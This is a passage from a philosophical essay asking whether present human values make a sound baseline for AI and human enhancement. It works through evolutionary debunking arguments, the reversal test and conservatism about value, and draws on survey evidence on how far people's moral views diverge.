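- **The result of a procedure, such as a vote.** Somebody has to decide whose preferences count. If people want to exclude digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation open to their ancestors, the exclusion is suspect.
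- **A stated moral aim, such as benefiting all sentient beings.** A debunking argument may rule an aim out, or bring back one that had seemed too implausible to consider.
- **Whatever the true moral theory recommends.** This looks safe, but the judgement that an AI should follow the true theory is itself a value judgement, so an argument against all values covers it too.

Constructivism protects values from being discredited by their origins less than one might hope. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if she learned certain facts about evolution. On a simple constructivist view, evidence for those facts is then evidence that her belief is false.

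How much harm an AI with our values would do depends on how far debunking arguments show that we are mistaken. If our moral ideas are roughly right but a little parochial, the results might be tolerable. If they are badly wrong, Dale and Saad would expect a moral catastrophe, though perhaps no worse than the catastrophes people already cause by acting on the same values.

Dale and Saad survey several responses. Designers could correct the discredited values, rely on other values, or use the AI only where the discredited values make no difference. They could also adopt a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Suppose a debunking argument lowers someone's confidence that only humans matter from 95 per cent to 70. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, nothing changes. If she weighs each theory by its probability, the view that other beings matter gets six times its previous weight.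 Dale and Saad note that both rules have problems, since the first does not account for how much is at stake and the second requires comparing value across very different theories.

They then consider four ways of training AI: copying human behaviour, inferring people's goals from what they do, learning from human ratings, and using many copies of a system to help train a more capable one. None looks adequate alone, partly because experts disagree about which responses to debunking arguments an AI should learn from. An AI that learned to give up prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribal feeling might also give up concern for friends and family, which has similar roots. An AI might also respond acceptably to each debunking argument but still end up with bad values after a series of them.

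Dale and Saad would rather an AI changed its values too little than too much, because people can later correct a value that was kept by mistake, while a mistaken change in a powerful system might be disastrous. They propose a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test it, they suggest giving the members fabricated evidence that evolution explains why people think premature death is bad, then asking them to vote on killing someone for a slightly larger budget. They report no such test, and say that whether the parliament would work is largely a question for experiment.

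Their caution is a good reason to start from present values, whether or not those values are correct. It is a weaker reason where a present value is already causing great harm. If lesser concern for animals is a mistake, keeping it while people make up their minds prolongs the harm to animals.

### Replies to the argument

Dale and Saad also mention "third-factor" explanations, which they associate with the philosopher David Enoch. In these explanations, something else may connect selection with the moral facts even if neither influenced the other. For example, if survival is usually good, then selection led people to value mostly good things by leading them to value what helps them survive. The agreement between their values and the moral facts would then not be a coincidence.

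This third-factor account assumes that survival is good, which is what selection would lead us to think. A defender can fairly reply that every check on a human ability has to use some human ability, as nobody can test eyesight without looking. But the raiders could argue in the same way. They could assume that victory over outsiders is good, observe that generations of war favoured people who loved victory, and conclude that their values are reliable. A third-factor account may entitle people to keep values they had no other reason to doubt, but it can't help them choose between two baselines.

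It is more convincing for suffering. Street objects that pain is bad only because the sufferer minds it, so its badness depends on an attitude. A realist can accept this and still say it is bad for someone to feel a pain she minds, whatever she or her torturer believes about it. Natural selection explains why burns hurt, but that explanation doesn't make the pain any less bad.

FitzPatrick argues that reasoning can correct what natural selection gave us. People learned quantum physics and algebraic topology by training evolved abilities that were not selected for either subject. Our ancestors also needed sound practical judgement, for instance about which mushrooms they ought not to eat. People may have extended this judgement until they could recognise good reasons for thinking it wrong to attack girls for going to school. He claims only that this is possible and consistent with the science.

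Street answers that reflection tests some values by others, so if nearly all of them are off track, people would be using bad values to correct bad values. But that premise is doubtful. Kahane thinks values vary too much between and within cultures for evolution to explain them all in any simple way. If a fair number are sound, people can use them to find the bad ones, as when someone who cares about suffering learns that foreigners suffer just as she does. The comparison with mathematics still seems too favorable to moral philosophy, because mathematicians agree far more on what counts as a proof than moral philosophers do on anything comparable. Even if FitzPatrick is right, his argument supports only values that people have examined well, and further examination might change those too.

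Some critics doubt the biology behind debunking arguments. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether the hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on are plausible. Rejecting those hypotheses would help defend our values if the real causes of our values included some grasp of moral truth. But Kahane points out that if the real causes were random genetic changes, our values would be harder to defend, because the process that produced them would be even more like tossing a coin.

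Kahane's main objection is that people who use debunking against their opponents can't stop it from applying to their own views. Natural selection explains self-interest at least as well as it explains kindness. If the argument discredits every value, it cannot show that one baseline is better than another. It doesn't favour a newly built AI over modified humans either, since the AI's values would come from human designers and training data. But Kahane allows that if evolution influenced some values much more than others, our confidence in each should fall in proportion to that influence. The argument could then help sort the values within a baseline, even if it could not rank whole baselines.

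### Conquest, status and chance

Selection is only one source of present values, and Street says her dilemma would work with any sufficiently influential cause that explained our values without appeal to moral truth. Philosophers have long made similar arguments about historical causes. Kahane cites Peter Singer's suggestion that we may think as we do about abortion, suicide and euthanasia because Christianity dominated our society for two thousand years. Kahane adds that Nietzsche would have called Singer's utilitarianism a leftover of Christianity too. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggests that we value accomplishment apart from pleasure only because early societies that did so fared better than the rest.

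Conquest can spread a value much as selection does. If the winners' descendants and subjects all grow up admiring obedience, its popularity reflects who won. Competition for status works faster, since people may come to hold whatever values they gain status by being seen to hold, and these can change within a generation. The spread of values very closely resembles Joyce's lottery where chance decided which missionary reached a village first.

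Critics can use these two kinds of debunking against both common and rare values, attributing a value that nearly every society holds to evolution and one that only a single society holds to history. But an unflattering origin isn't enough to discredit a belief. Trade and conquest helped spread the numerals most of the world now uses, yet nobody doubts arithmetic because of this, since anyone can check the sums. Values are harder to check, but it counts in a value's favour if it persuaded people who stood to lose by it, as when a slave owner came to think slavery wrong and freed his slaves. Status or fashion might explain some such cases, but self-interest doesn't, and others can assess the reasons he gave.

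### Which values the argument weakens

The most doubtful values are those that rest mainly on intuition, are well explained by selection or history, and find little support when people look for reasons. Lesser concern for outsiders is the clearest case. Dale and Saad list attempts to debunk prejudice in favour of our own species and the desire for retribution. Both values seem vulnerable, though defenders of retribution would say they have reasons for it. A later generation that held these values less strongly would not be worse merely because it differed from us.

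Given the origins of human values, universal agreement no longer supports devotion to one's children, but the other reasons for it remain. Those origins do little to discredit the belief that suffering is bad. They also do little to discredit the wish for one's values to be right, because someone without that wish would have no reason to care where her values came from.

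## Why the present should be the reference point

Anyone who judges later generations by present values has to explain why those values should be the standard, since every past generation could have judged its successors by its own values.

### The same argument in 1800

In England in 1800, the law of coverture gave a husband his wife's wages and nearly all the movable property she brought to the marriage, unless her family had put it in a trust. A wife could not make contracts in her own name, and if the couple separated, her husband could keep the children. Mary Wollstonecraft and a few others had attacked the subjection of wives, but most people thought it natural, and many thought it kind because they believed husbands protected their wives.

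A gentleman of that year could have used the continuity argument to conclude that slightly cleverer English people would have pretty good values too. But by the end of the century, wives could own property and keep their wages. If he judged this change by his own values, he would consider it a decline, while almost everyone in England now thinks it was an improvement.

The time-symmetry objection is that people in any period can make the continuity argument with equal confidence, but their values conflict, so they can't all be using a good standard.

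The objection is stronger against using present values as a standard than against using them as a starting point. England went from the values of 1800 to property rights for married women in about eighty years, largely because reformers argued with people who had grown up with those values. A defender could even say that the gentleman was right and that his values were good enough to build on, but that would mean "pretty good" values can still approve of coverture, and ours may approve of something equally bad that we haven't noticed.

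To claim more than this, a defender has to find a relevant difference between 1800 and now. The difference can't be that our views about marriage are right, because the gentleman would say the same about his.

One possible difference is that people now have more information. Few people in 1800 had seen a woman practise medicine or sit in a legislature, so they could believe that women were incapable of it. Nobody can reasonably believe that now, and the gentleman would have to agree that knowing more is an advantage. But better information settles a moral dispute only where the dispute was about facts, and some of his contemporaries would have said that a wife should obey her husband however able she was.

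More people also have a say now. The legislators and judges who upheld coverture were all men, and many of them benefited from it. English law already required judges to hear both sides before deciding a case, so coverture failed the gentleman's own standard of a fair hearing. Our practices fail the same standard wherever those they affect still have no say.

A defender can also argue that people have found and fixed some serious moral mistakes since 1800. If the history bears this out, it is some evidence that they will fix others.

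These reasons only support comparing one period's values with another's. We may be better placed to judge than the gentleman was, but people in 2200 may be better placed than we are, and then the same reasons would favour their values over ours. They might instead know more but let fewer people speak, in which case our values could be the better standard in that respect. The case for a period's values depends on how its people came to hold them, not on the date.

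### The reversal test

People may also favour the present simply because they are used to it. Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for a state of affairs because it is the present one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep their service and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their less reliable service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

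Bostrom and Ord suspect that the same bias lies behind much of the opposition to raising human intelligence, even by safe means. Their reversal test is a way to check:

1. Someone claims that increasing a trait would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would have good consequences.
3. If the answer is no, the person seems to believe that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction makes things worse.
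4. Few of the possible levels of a trait are local optima, so it would be surprising if the present level happened to be one. The person has to explain why it is, or why we should stay where we are anyway.
5. If the person can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Opponents of enhancement can pass this test. Michael Sandel, a philosopher who objects to parents choosing their children's genes, seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children, so he would welcome a reduction. The US President's Council on Bioethics did less well. It worried about much longer lives and said it did not want shorter ones either, but Bostrom and Ord complain that it then dropped the subject.

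The double reversal test uses a thought experiment in which a poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for this, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later the poison starts to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become cleverer than they have ever been. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to add more poison to the water to prevent this. Anyone who agrees has accepted the higher level of intelligence, and so has a strong reason to favour the therapy even without the poison.

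The story works because "the status quo" can mean either the present level of a trait or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. When the poison disappears, a person can't preserve both.

### Testing a value

Bostrom and Ord apply their test to intelligence, but we can also apply it to a value such as concern for strangers. Suppose the average person who unexpectedly received £100 would give £10 of it to strangers in need. Most people would think it bad if this fell to £5. Anyone who thinks it would also be bad if it rose to £20 has to explain why £10 is better than either. Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of explanation.

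**Evolutionary adaptation.** Natural selection may already have found the best level of a trait, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument only if the trait has the same role and drawbacks as in the Pleistocene, selection had time to find the best level, and what helped our ancestors reproduce also helps people live well. Concern for strangers meets these conditions poorly, since anyone with a bank account can now help people a thousand miles away. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) argues against Bostrom and Ord that innate inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. They may, but an inclination can help the person who has it without being fair to others.

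One reason to use present values as the reference point is that changing them would be disruptive. The metric system may be better than the one Americans use, but switching would be expensive. Similarly, charities, tax laws and families all rely on people being about as generous as they are now. But the disruption would happen once, and the benefits would last. This argument is also weakest against gradual changes, which give institutions time to adjust.

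Changing human values is risky. More generous people, for example, might be easier to swindle, or too eager to fight wars on behalf of oppressed foreigners. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen gains such as literature, music or humour.

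The risk of change is a better reason to keep our present values than to keep our present level of intelligence. People who lose some of their intelligence will usually want it back, but people who lose some of their concern for strangers may not miss it. This is a reason to test changes to values while people can still undo them, not to rule out all changes.

**Effects on persons.** Some philosophers think we should benefit only people who exist already or will exist whatever we do. On their view, we have no general duty to create people with better lives, and a very large change to a living person might replace her with somebody else. But Bostrom and Ord point out that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. Most people alive would probably gain from greater concern for strangers, since each of us is a stranger to nearly everyone else.

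Values also give us a reason, which intelligence doesn't, to use the present as the reference point. Whatever a person's level of concern for strangers, acting on any other level looks worse to that person. Suppose a woman divides her £100 so as to maximise (1 − *w*) log *s* + *w* log *t*, where *s* is what she keeps, *t* is what she gives away and *w* is the weight she puts on strangers. She will give £100 × *w*. If *w* is 0.1, she gives £10 and thinks that giving £5 or £20 would be a mistake. If *w* were 0.2, she would give £20 and think £10 was too little.

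So she can explain why she prefers the present level, and accusing her of status quo bias would be unfair. But her explanation is not evidence that this level is good, because the raiders in the earlier example could defend their love of cruelty in the same way. Real people are less consistent than this formula. Many think that they and everyone else care too little about strangers. They pass the reversal test, as Sandel does, because they would like to move in one direction, but this means that the present level of concern is not their standard.

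The double reversal test also applies to concern for strangers. Suppose a long war makes people suspicious of strangers, and schools respond with lessons that permanently restore their concern to its old level. When peace returns, the suspicion fades and people become kinder than before the war. Hardly anyone would want the government to spread suspicion to reverse this. This suggests that the lessons would have been a good idea even without the war.

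Someone might object to spreading suspicion only because it is wrong to make people worse on purpose, whatever level of concern is best. Bostrom and Ord allow that such a reason may distinguish the two cases, and claim only that the consequences are about the same. They also imagine repeating the poison story many times, with intelligence rising each time. If the war story were repeated often enough, people would care as much about every stranger as about their own children, and many of us would want to stop before then. The test can therefore suggest that the present level of concern is too low without implying that more is always better.

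Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's test needs modifying, that it is useful in fewer circumstances than they think, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof.

### Favouring what exists

The reversal test assumes that we should choose whichever level has the best consequences. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) rejects this way of choosing and defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. This evaluative conservatism has little to do with party politics. A village might keep its medieval church although an architect has offered to build a finer one on the site. The villagers may value the church as the particular thing it is, or because of their own connection with it, such as having married there. Cohen distinguishes these two ways of valuing, and adds more briefly that people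 must accept some things as given.

*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) explains many such cases differently. If a building's history contributes to its value, the old church may be more valuable than the new one, so people who want to maximise value should keep it too. The paper grants that we may still have stronger reasons to preserve some valuable things than to create others like them. A blog post, *Against Conservatism About Value*, argues more bluntly that Cohen's view is status quo bias turned into a theory.

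Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, accepts that Cohen's view is closely connected to status quo bias but denies that this discredits the view. He uses "status quo bias" for any tendency to prefer a state because it is the present one, justified or not, and argues that the tendency is sometimes fully rational. In the Book of Job, for example, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Nebel thinks Job still had reason to want the first children preserved and to regret that others had replaced them. In his view, existing things of value give us reasons like these, which we would not have if the things did not exist.

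Someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence can then argue that either change would damage something valuable, such as our existing ways of life. Nebel says this only partly defends their position, because the reasons for raising intelligence may be stronger.

The double reversal test casts doubt on even a partial defence. When the poison starts to disappear from the water, people have a valuable way of life that depends on their present level of intelligence. Nebel's principle then seems to give them some reason to add more poison. He could reply that other reasons outweigh this one, but it is hard to believe that they have any reason to add poison at all.

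It is also unclear how the principle would have helped in 1800. Nebel says injustice and harm have negative value, so the principle gives us no reason to preserve them. When good and bad come together, as with the pyramids and slavery in ancient Egypt, he thinks the injustice usually matters more. The gentleman could have agreed with all of this and still defended coverture, because he thought it was a valuable institution. Evaluative conservatism gives people a reason to keep their good values, but they must already know which of their values are good.

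Kaarel seems to share some of Cohen's attitude. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* describes humanity as already occupying a rare and excellent region of the space of possible minds. Smarter humans would join existing institutions and continue existing artistic, scientific and political traditions, and Kaarel considers this continuity good in itself. Someone could agree with this and still think present values are wrong about many things.

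### Values relative to a species

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends the present as a standard more directly. He accepts moderate enhancement, which would take people up to or slightly beyond present human limits, and opposes radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond. He thinks members of one species may properly value experiences and achievements that have no such value for members of another. Human spectators care about a marathon partly because they have some idea of what it is like to run to exhaustion. If a radically enhanced runner finished in minutes, they might not care. She might also come to find her earlier races and friendships boring. Agar thinks people should judge such a change by the values they have now, even if they would be delighted with it afterwards.

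Agar's argument is plausible for someone deciding about her own life. If a pill would make her love counting blades of grass, her future enjoyment is a poor reason to take it. But *Australopithecus* could have used the same argument to turn down music and humour. Agar could reply that they would have been right to refuse, since music and humour were not valuable for them. That reply is consistent, but it only justifies protecting the individuals who would have to change. Their distant descendants would grow up with different values and would lose nothing they had ever cared about.

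Agar's acceptance of moderate enhancement creates another problem. Each generation could improve slightly on the last, judging the improvement by its own values, until the total change was radical by the first generation's standards. To prevent this, Agar would have to reject one of the moderate steps or judge all of them by the first generation's values.

### Changing people to keep their values

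In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) conclude that Cohen's view provides no sweeping objection to human enhancement, though it may limit how people should pursue it. They add that it may even support enhancements that preserve valuable features of human beings.

Some defenders of enhancement build on this suggestion to argue that enhancement may be necessary to conserve present values. They point out that technology is changing the conditions those values depend on, whether or not anyone alters human biology. Work gives people skill and standing as well as an income. Democratic government is legitimate partly because citizens can understand decisions and take part in them. People also value what they achieve themselves. Machines that do the work, make the decisions or take over everyday tasks could undermine all of these.

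If a hospital buys robots that operate better than a surgeon who has spent decades mastering her craft, her patients may benefit, but she loses the work that gave her life much of its meaning. If drugs or implants could steady her hands and improve her concentration, the hospital might get better results and she could keep operating. Similarly, citizens who could reason better might be able to follow and challenge decisions that would otherwise be left to software.

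A conservative could reply that it would be simpler to restrict the machines. Defenders of enhancement doubt that this is feasible, because machines are already part of everyday life and employers have strong incentives to use them. Enhancement might also weaken other values, such as the gratitude for unearned gifts that Sandel wants to protect. It is also unclear whether enhancement could keep up with machines, which are improving quickly, while today's drugs have modest effects. Defenders say this makes research on enhancement more urgent, but that doesn't make the research more likely to succeed.

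Even if the plan fails, it shows that conserving values is a different policy from forbidding changes to people. A ban on enhancing surgeons would leave the surgeon as she was but do nothing to save her work. Anyone who wants to keep present values has to consider how those values would fare if people stayed the same while everything around them changed.

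## Whether there is one set of present values

People disagree about sex, punishment, religion, animals and what they owe to strangers, so anyone who wants to conserve present values, or to judge later values by them, has to say whose values they mean.

### What "humanity's values" could refer to

People disagree openly about assisted dying, for example. Some think a doctor who helps a dying patient end her life is merciful, and others think he is a murderer.

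If humanity's view is taken to be the average of everyone's views, it may be a view that nobody holds. Researchers could ask everyone to rate how justifiable assisted dying is on a scale from 0 to 1. A mean of 0.5 could come from nearly everyone being unsure, or from half the people answering 0 and the other half answering 1.

The standard might instead be the values that nearly everyone accepts. People almost everywhere think it is wrong to kill a neighbour for amusement, for example, and hardly anyone wants a machine to replace humanity with meaningless molecular shapes. But these shared values can't settle whether assisted dying is wrong, because people disagree about that, and they probably give even less guidance about digital minds.

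The laws that parliaments pass and courts apply, and the things people make and buy in markets, depend on power and habit as well as on values. A parliament may keep a ban on assisted dying because its members fear a well-organised minority, even if most voters would lift it. Someone who thinks of humanity as a single agent, and infers its values from these results much as we judge a company by what it does, may therefore mistake the effects of power or habit for humanity's values.

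Present human values may exist only as each person's own values. Then nobody has to combine them, but there are several billion standards, and a future that is good by one may be terrible by another.

The individual version of Kaarel's continuity argument needs only each person's own values. Defenders of the collective version have to choose among the average, the shared core and the institutions, or show that the choice makes no difference.

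### When majorities contradict one another

Voting seems a natural way to turn personal values into collective ones. Suppose a country consists of three equally large groups and must choose a policy on selecting embryos for intelligence. It can leave selection to the market, offer it free to all parents, or ban it.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarians | Market | Free to all | Ban |
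| Egalitarians | Free to all | Ban | Market |
| Religious objectors | Ban | Market | Free to all |

The libertarians want parents to choose, and would rather have the state pay for selection than forbid it. The egalitarians most fear that only the rich will have cleverer children. The objectors think selection is wrong, and would most hate paying for it through their taxes.

Libertarians and objectors prefer the market to free provision. Libertarians and egalitarians prefer free provision to a ban. Egalitarians and objectors prefer a ban to the market. Whatever the country does, two thirds of its people would prefer something else. Majority preferences form a cycle even though each group's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

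If parliament votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result, so whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three. If the first vote is between the market and free provision, the market wins and then loses to the ban. If the first vote is between the ban and the market, the ban wins and then loses to free provision.

Scoring the options doesn't produce a winner either. If each group gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, all three options get three points. Adding up how strongly people feel might break the tie, but someone has to decide how an objector's horror compares with an egalitarian's resentment, which is itself a value judgement. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is general. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always produce a consistent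 collective ranking and also satisfy a few mild conditions, such as that no single person dictates the result.

Majority preferences among three options can't form a cycle if one option is a compromise that nobody ranks last, and many political questions have such a compromise. Nearly everyone in the example would rank human extinction below all three policies, so any sensible method of combining their rankings would reject it. "The present values" can therefore be definite enough to rule out a catastrophe without determining the best policy on disputed questions.

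### How far apart people are

In 2016 researchers launched the Moral Machine, a website that shows users a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks whom it should kill. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. Users strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Nearly half a million users also answered questions about themselves, and among them no difference in age, gender, income, education, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences measured.

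Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters and found that the strength of the preferences varied a good deal between them. The preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that contains Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the one that contains Latin America. People can agree that youth and numbers both count and still disagree about whether to save one child or three pensioners.

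The average preferences in the experiment also differ from an institution's position. A German government commission on automated driving said in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age, but one of the strongest preferences in the data was for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that ignores this preference will have to explain itself when a car kills a child, though they do not say that the commission should have followed the public.

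*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) accepts the Moral Machine's results as a summary of cultural preferences, but objects to drawing moral conclusions from them, because preferences are only facts about people. It also criticizes the summary for omitting widespread racial and ethnic bias. If researchers propose average preferences as the standard but leave out prejudices because prejudices are bad, they are already using another standard to decide what goes into the average.

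The users chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge that these users may not represent their countries. The World Values Survey is better in this respect because it has questioned samples of national populations, in waves since 1981. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) uses answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to measure how far apart countries' average answers were on 40 questions included in every wave. The averages had moved further apart on 27 of the 40. The spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent on euthanasia, and by 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in children.

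The change was large in some countries. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 per cent in the country's earliest survey to 18 per cent in its latest. In Pakistan, the share rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

Most of the divergence happened in the earlier waves. In the 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the 2010s did not differ significantly from the 2000s. Jackson and Medvedev also found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which had grown in some and shrunk in others. They caution that a different set of questions might give a different result.

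Newer work offers more hope of finding common values. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, estimated how opinion had moved on 33 moral issues in 94 societies. They randomly split the societies into two halves 300 times and compared the changes in each half. The correlation between the halves was never below 0.57. Opinions on a given issue tended to move the same way around the world, though at different speeds.

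Strimling and colleagues explain this by the arguments people use. Nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, but only some also respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. So an opinion that the more widely accepted arguments favour should slowly gain ground, and gain it faster where more people respond to those arguments alone. To measure which opinions had this advantage, they asked 965 Americans and Greeks which arguments could support each side of each issue. The Americans' and Greeks' answers agreed almost perfectly. The size of the advantage correlated with how opinion had moved, with a coefficient of 0.63.

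These findings are compatible with growing differences. Between 2000 and about 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both moved in the same direction, but the gap between them grew by half. If both keep rising, Canada will reach the top of the scale and Hong Kong may catch up. But this can't explain every difference, because Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. The theory also failed badly on immigration. The widely accepted arguments favour giving immigrants the same rights as citizens, yet support for doing so fell.

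Both studies rely heavily on the same surveys, so they are not independent. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues collected their own data from 25,422 people in 90 societies, about matters such as whether it is appropriate to sing on a bus or argue in a library. For 22 societies, they could compare answers about 12 kinds of behaviour with answers from a survey twenty years earlier. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, but arguing in only three. Here too, most societies had moved in the same direction, though manners are not the deepest values. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey is dated 2024–2026, and its results should help show whether the divergence on moral questions has really stopped.

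### Disagreement about facts

Much of this disagreement may be about facts rather than values. Suppose one mother smacks her son because she thinks it will keep him out of prison, and her neighbour never smacks hers because she thinks smacking makes boys violent. Both want their sons to grow up safe and decent, so a good enough study of smacking could end the dispute. But if the first mother would smack her son whatever the effects, because she thinks a disobedient child deserves pain, no study will end it. Philosophers call a disagreement fundamental if it would survive when both sides had all the relevant information and reasoned well.

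Differences in circumstances can also look like differences in values. In a country without pensions, parents may value obedience because an obedient son will support them when they are old. If they moved to a country with pensions, such as Australia, they might care less about obedience even though what they ultimately want hasn't changed.

The most direct test would be to give both sides the same evidence, check that they believe it, and ask them again, but checking is difficult because people who dislike a conclusion tend to distrust the evidence for it. It is simpler to stipulate the facts, as the Moral Machine does by showing every user exactly who will die in each case. The differences between countries over sparing the young are therefore hard to attribute to different beliefs about the accident. Users may still bring in outside beliefs. Those in poorer countries with weaker institutions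 were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and Awad and colleagues suggest this was probably because they were used to seeing people break rules.

Average incomes in Canada and Hong Kong were about the same in 2000 and roughly doubled in both by 2020, but their attitudes to homosexuality still moved further apart. This is some evidence that wealth does not explain the difference, although Hong Kong had also passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997.

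The agreement between Greeks and Americans also matters here. They could say which arguments support the side they reject, so people on opposite sides often understand one another's case. They seem to disagree about how much weight an argument deserves, such as one from purity, and more information may not change that.

People who disagree about values may still agree to give weight to experience. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) reports a trial in which a language model interviewed 500 Americans about the values they would apply to divisive questions, such as how to advise someone about abortion, and participants voted on which values were wisest. Values that came from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked near the top, and 89 per cent of participants thought the final result fair, even if their own value had not won. People can think a result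 fair without sharing the values it favours, so this is stronger evidence of a common standard for settling disputes than of a common answer. It leaves open whether people would converge if they reflected for much longer.

### What lasting disagreement would mean

In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that fundamental moral disagreement, if it exists, counts against objective moral truth. He thought the variety of moral codes was easier to explain by the different ways people live than by most societies perceiving the same moral facts badly. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

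Realists reply that disagreement doesn't show that moral questions have no true answers, since people disagreed for centuries about the age of the Earth. They add that self-interest, religious authority and bad information affect moral disputes unusually strongly, so we should expect these disputes to last even if there are true answers. This explanation is reasonable but hard to test, because if a realist attributes every stubborn disagreement to hidden bias, no disagreement could count against realism. Geologists also had a method that eventually settled their question, and moral philosophers have no method as reliable.

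The premise that present human values are a good baseline faces some difficulty whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, then whenever two groups really contradict each other on a moral question, at least one of them is wrong. If there are none, there may be no single standard for judging the claim that "humanity's values are pretty good".

A defender can say that all these groups have good enough values. Australians and Pakistanis disagree about divorce and obedience, but both love their children, keep promises and hate cruelty, and perhaps that is what "pretty good" means. This is probably the best defence available. But if both sets of values are good enough, then gradually changing Australian values into Pakistani ones would also have a good enough result. Many Australians would regard that as a disaster, and many Pakistanis would feel the same about the reverse. So the defender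 has to either accept changes that large or say that some people's present values are not good enough.

### Disagreement with oneself

Even one person's values may not be definite. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life each patient would gain, their number of dependent children, their past drinking and the number of violent crimes they had committed. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 choices each over about two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the features reordered so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

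On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and much less consistent when the features were more evenly balanced. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. A person's models matched slightly less closely when the sessions were further apart.

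Some of these changes may be what the paper calls legitimate. For example, a participant who has thought about kidney allocation for a week may decide that past drinking shouldn't count. Other changes are noise, from causes such as tiredness or inattention. Anyone designing an AI to allocate kidneys would want it to follow the legitimate changes and ignore the noise.

People who are working out what they care about can make the same choices as people who are getting bored. The steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which might have been due to either. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot settle this, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. Those reasons are imperfect evidence too, because people can invent them afterwards. Repeated choices within a session offer another clue, since someone who picks one patient at the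 start of an hour and the other at the end has probably not changed their moral principles in that time.

The choices were hypothetical, the participants were not doctors, and two weeks is a short time, so the study provides little evidence about how people's values change over a life. It is more relevant to how precisely anyone could use a person's present values as a baseline. Suppose a woman contradicts herself on one hard choice in eight. If, after some mild enhancement, she also departs from her old answers on one in eight, her values may not have changed. But if nearly all the new answers go the same way, for instance against patients with criminal records, something has changed, even though the number of different answers is no larger.

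### Averages and the worst members

Human values could be good on average even if a few people have very bad ones. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes callousness, lack of remorse and a willingness to manipulate others. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 15 studies and estimated that 4.5 per cent of adults have it. The estimate was only 1.2 per cent with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which many researchers regard as the best instrument. The figure therefore depends heavily on where researchers set the threshold, and many people above it never commit a serious crime. Still, if the lower estimate held worldwide, which nobody has established, about 70 million adults would have psychopathy.

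Whether people with unusual values matter more than the average depends on how people's actions combine. A country's charitable giving is the sum of many small decisions, so a few people who give nothing hardly affect it. The average is also a fair guide when the majority can restrain everyone else, as it usually can with thieves.

The worst member of a group matters when one person acting alone can do great harm. If a fraction *p* of the population is dangerously callous, the chance that a random group of *n* people contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1.2 per cent, that is about 11 per cent for a group of ten and 70 per cent for a group of a hundred. So a project that enhanced a hundred ordinary people would probably include someone callous, and the kindness of the other 99 would help little if that person could build a weapon they couldn't stop. Screening would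 lower the chance if callous people could not fool the screeners. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised the possibility that ordinary differences between decent people might matter nearly as much if one of them had enough power.

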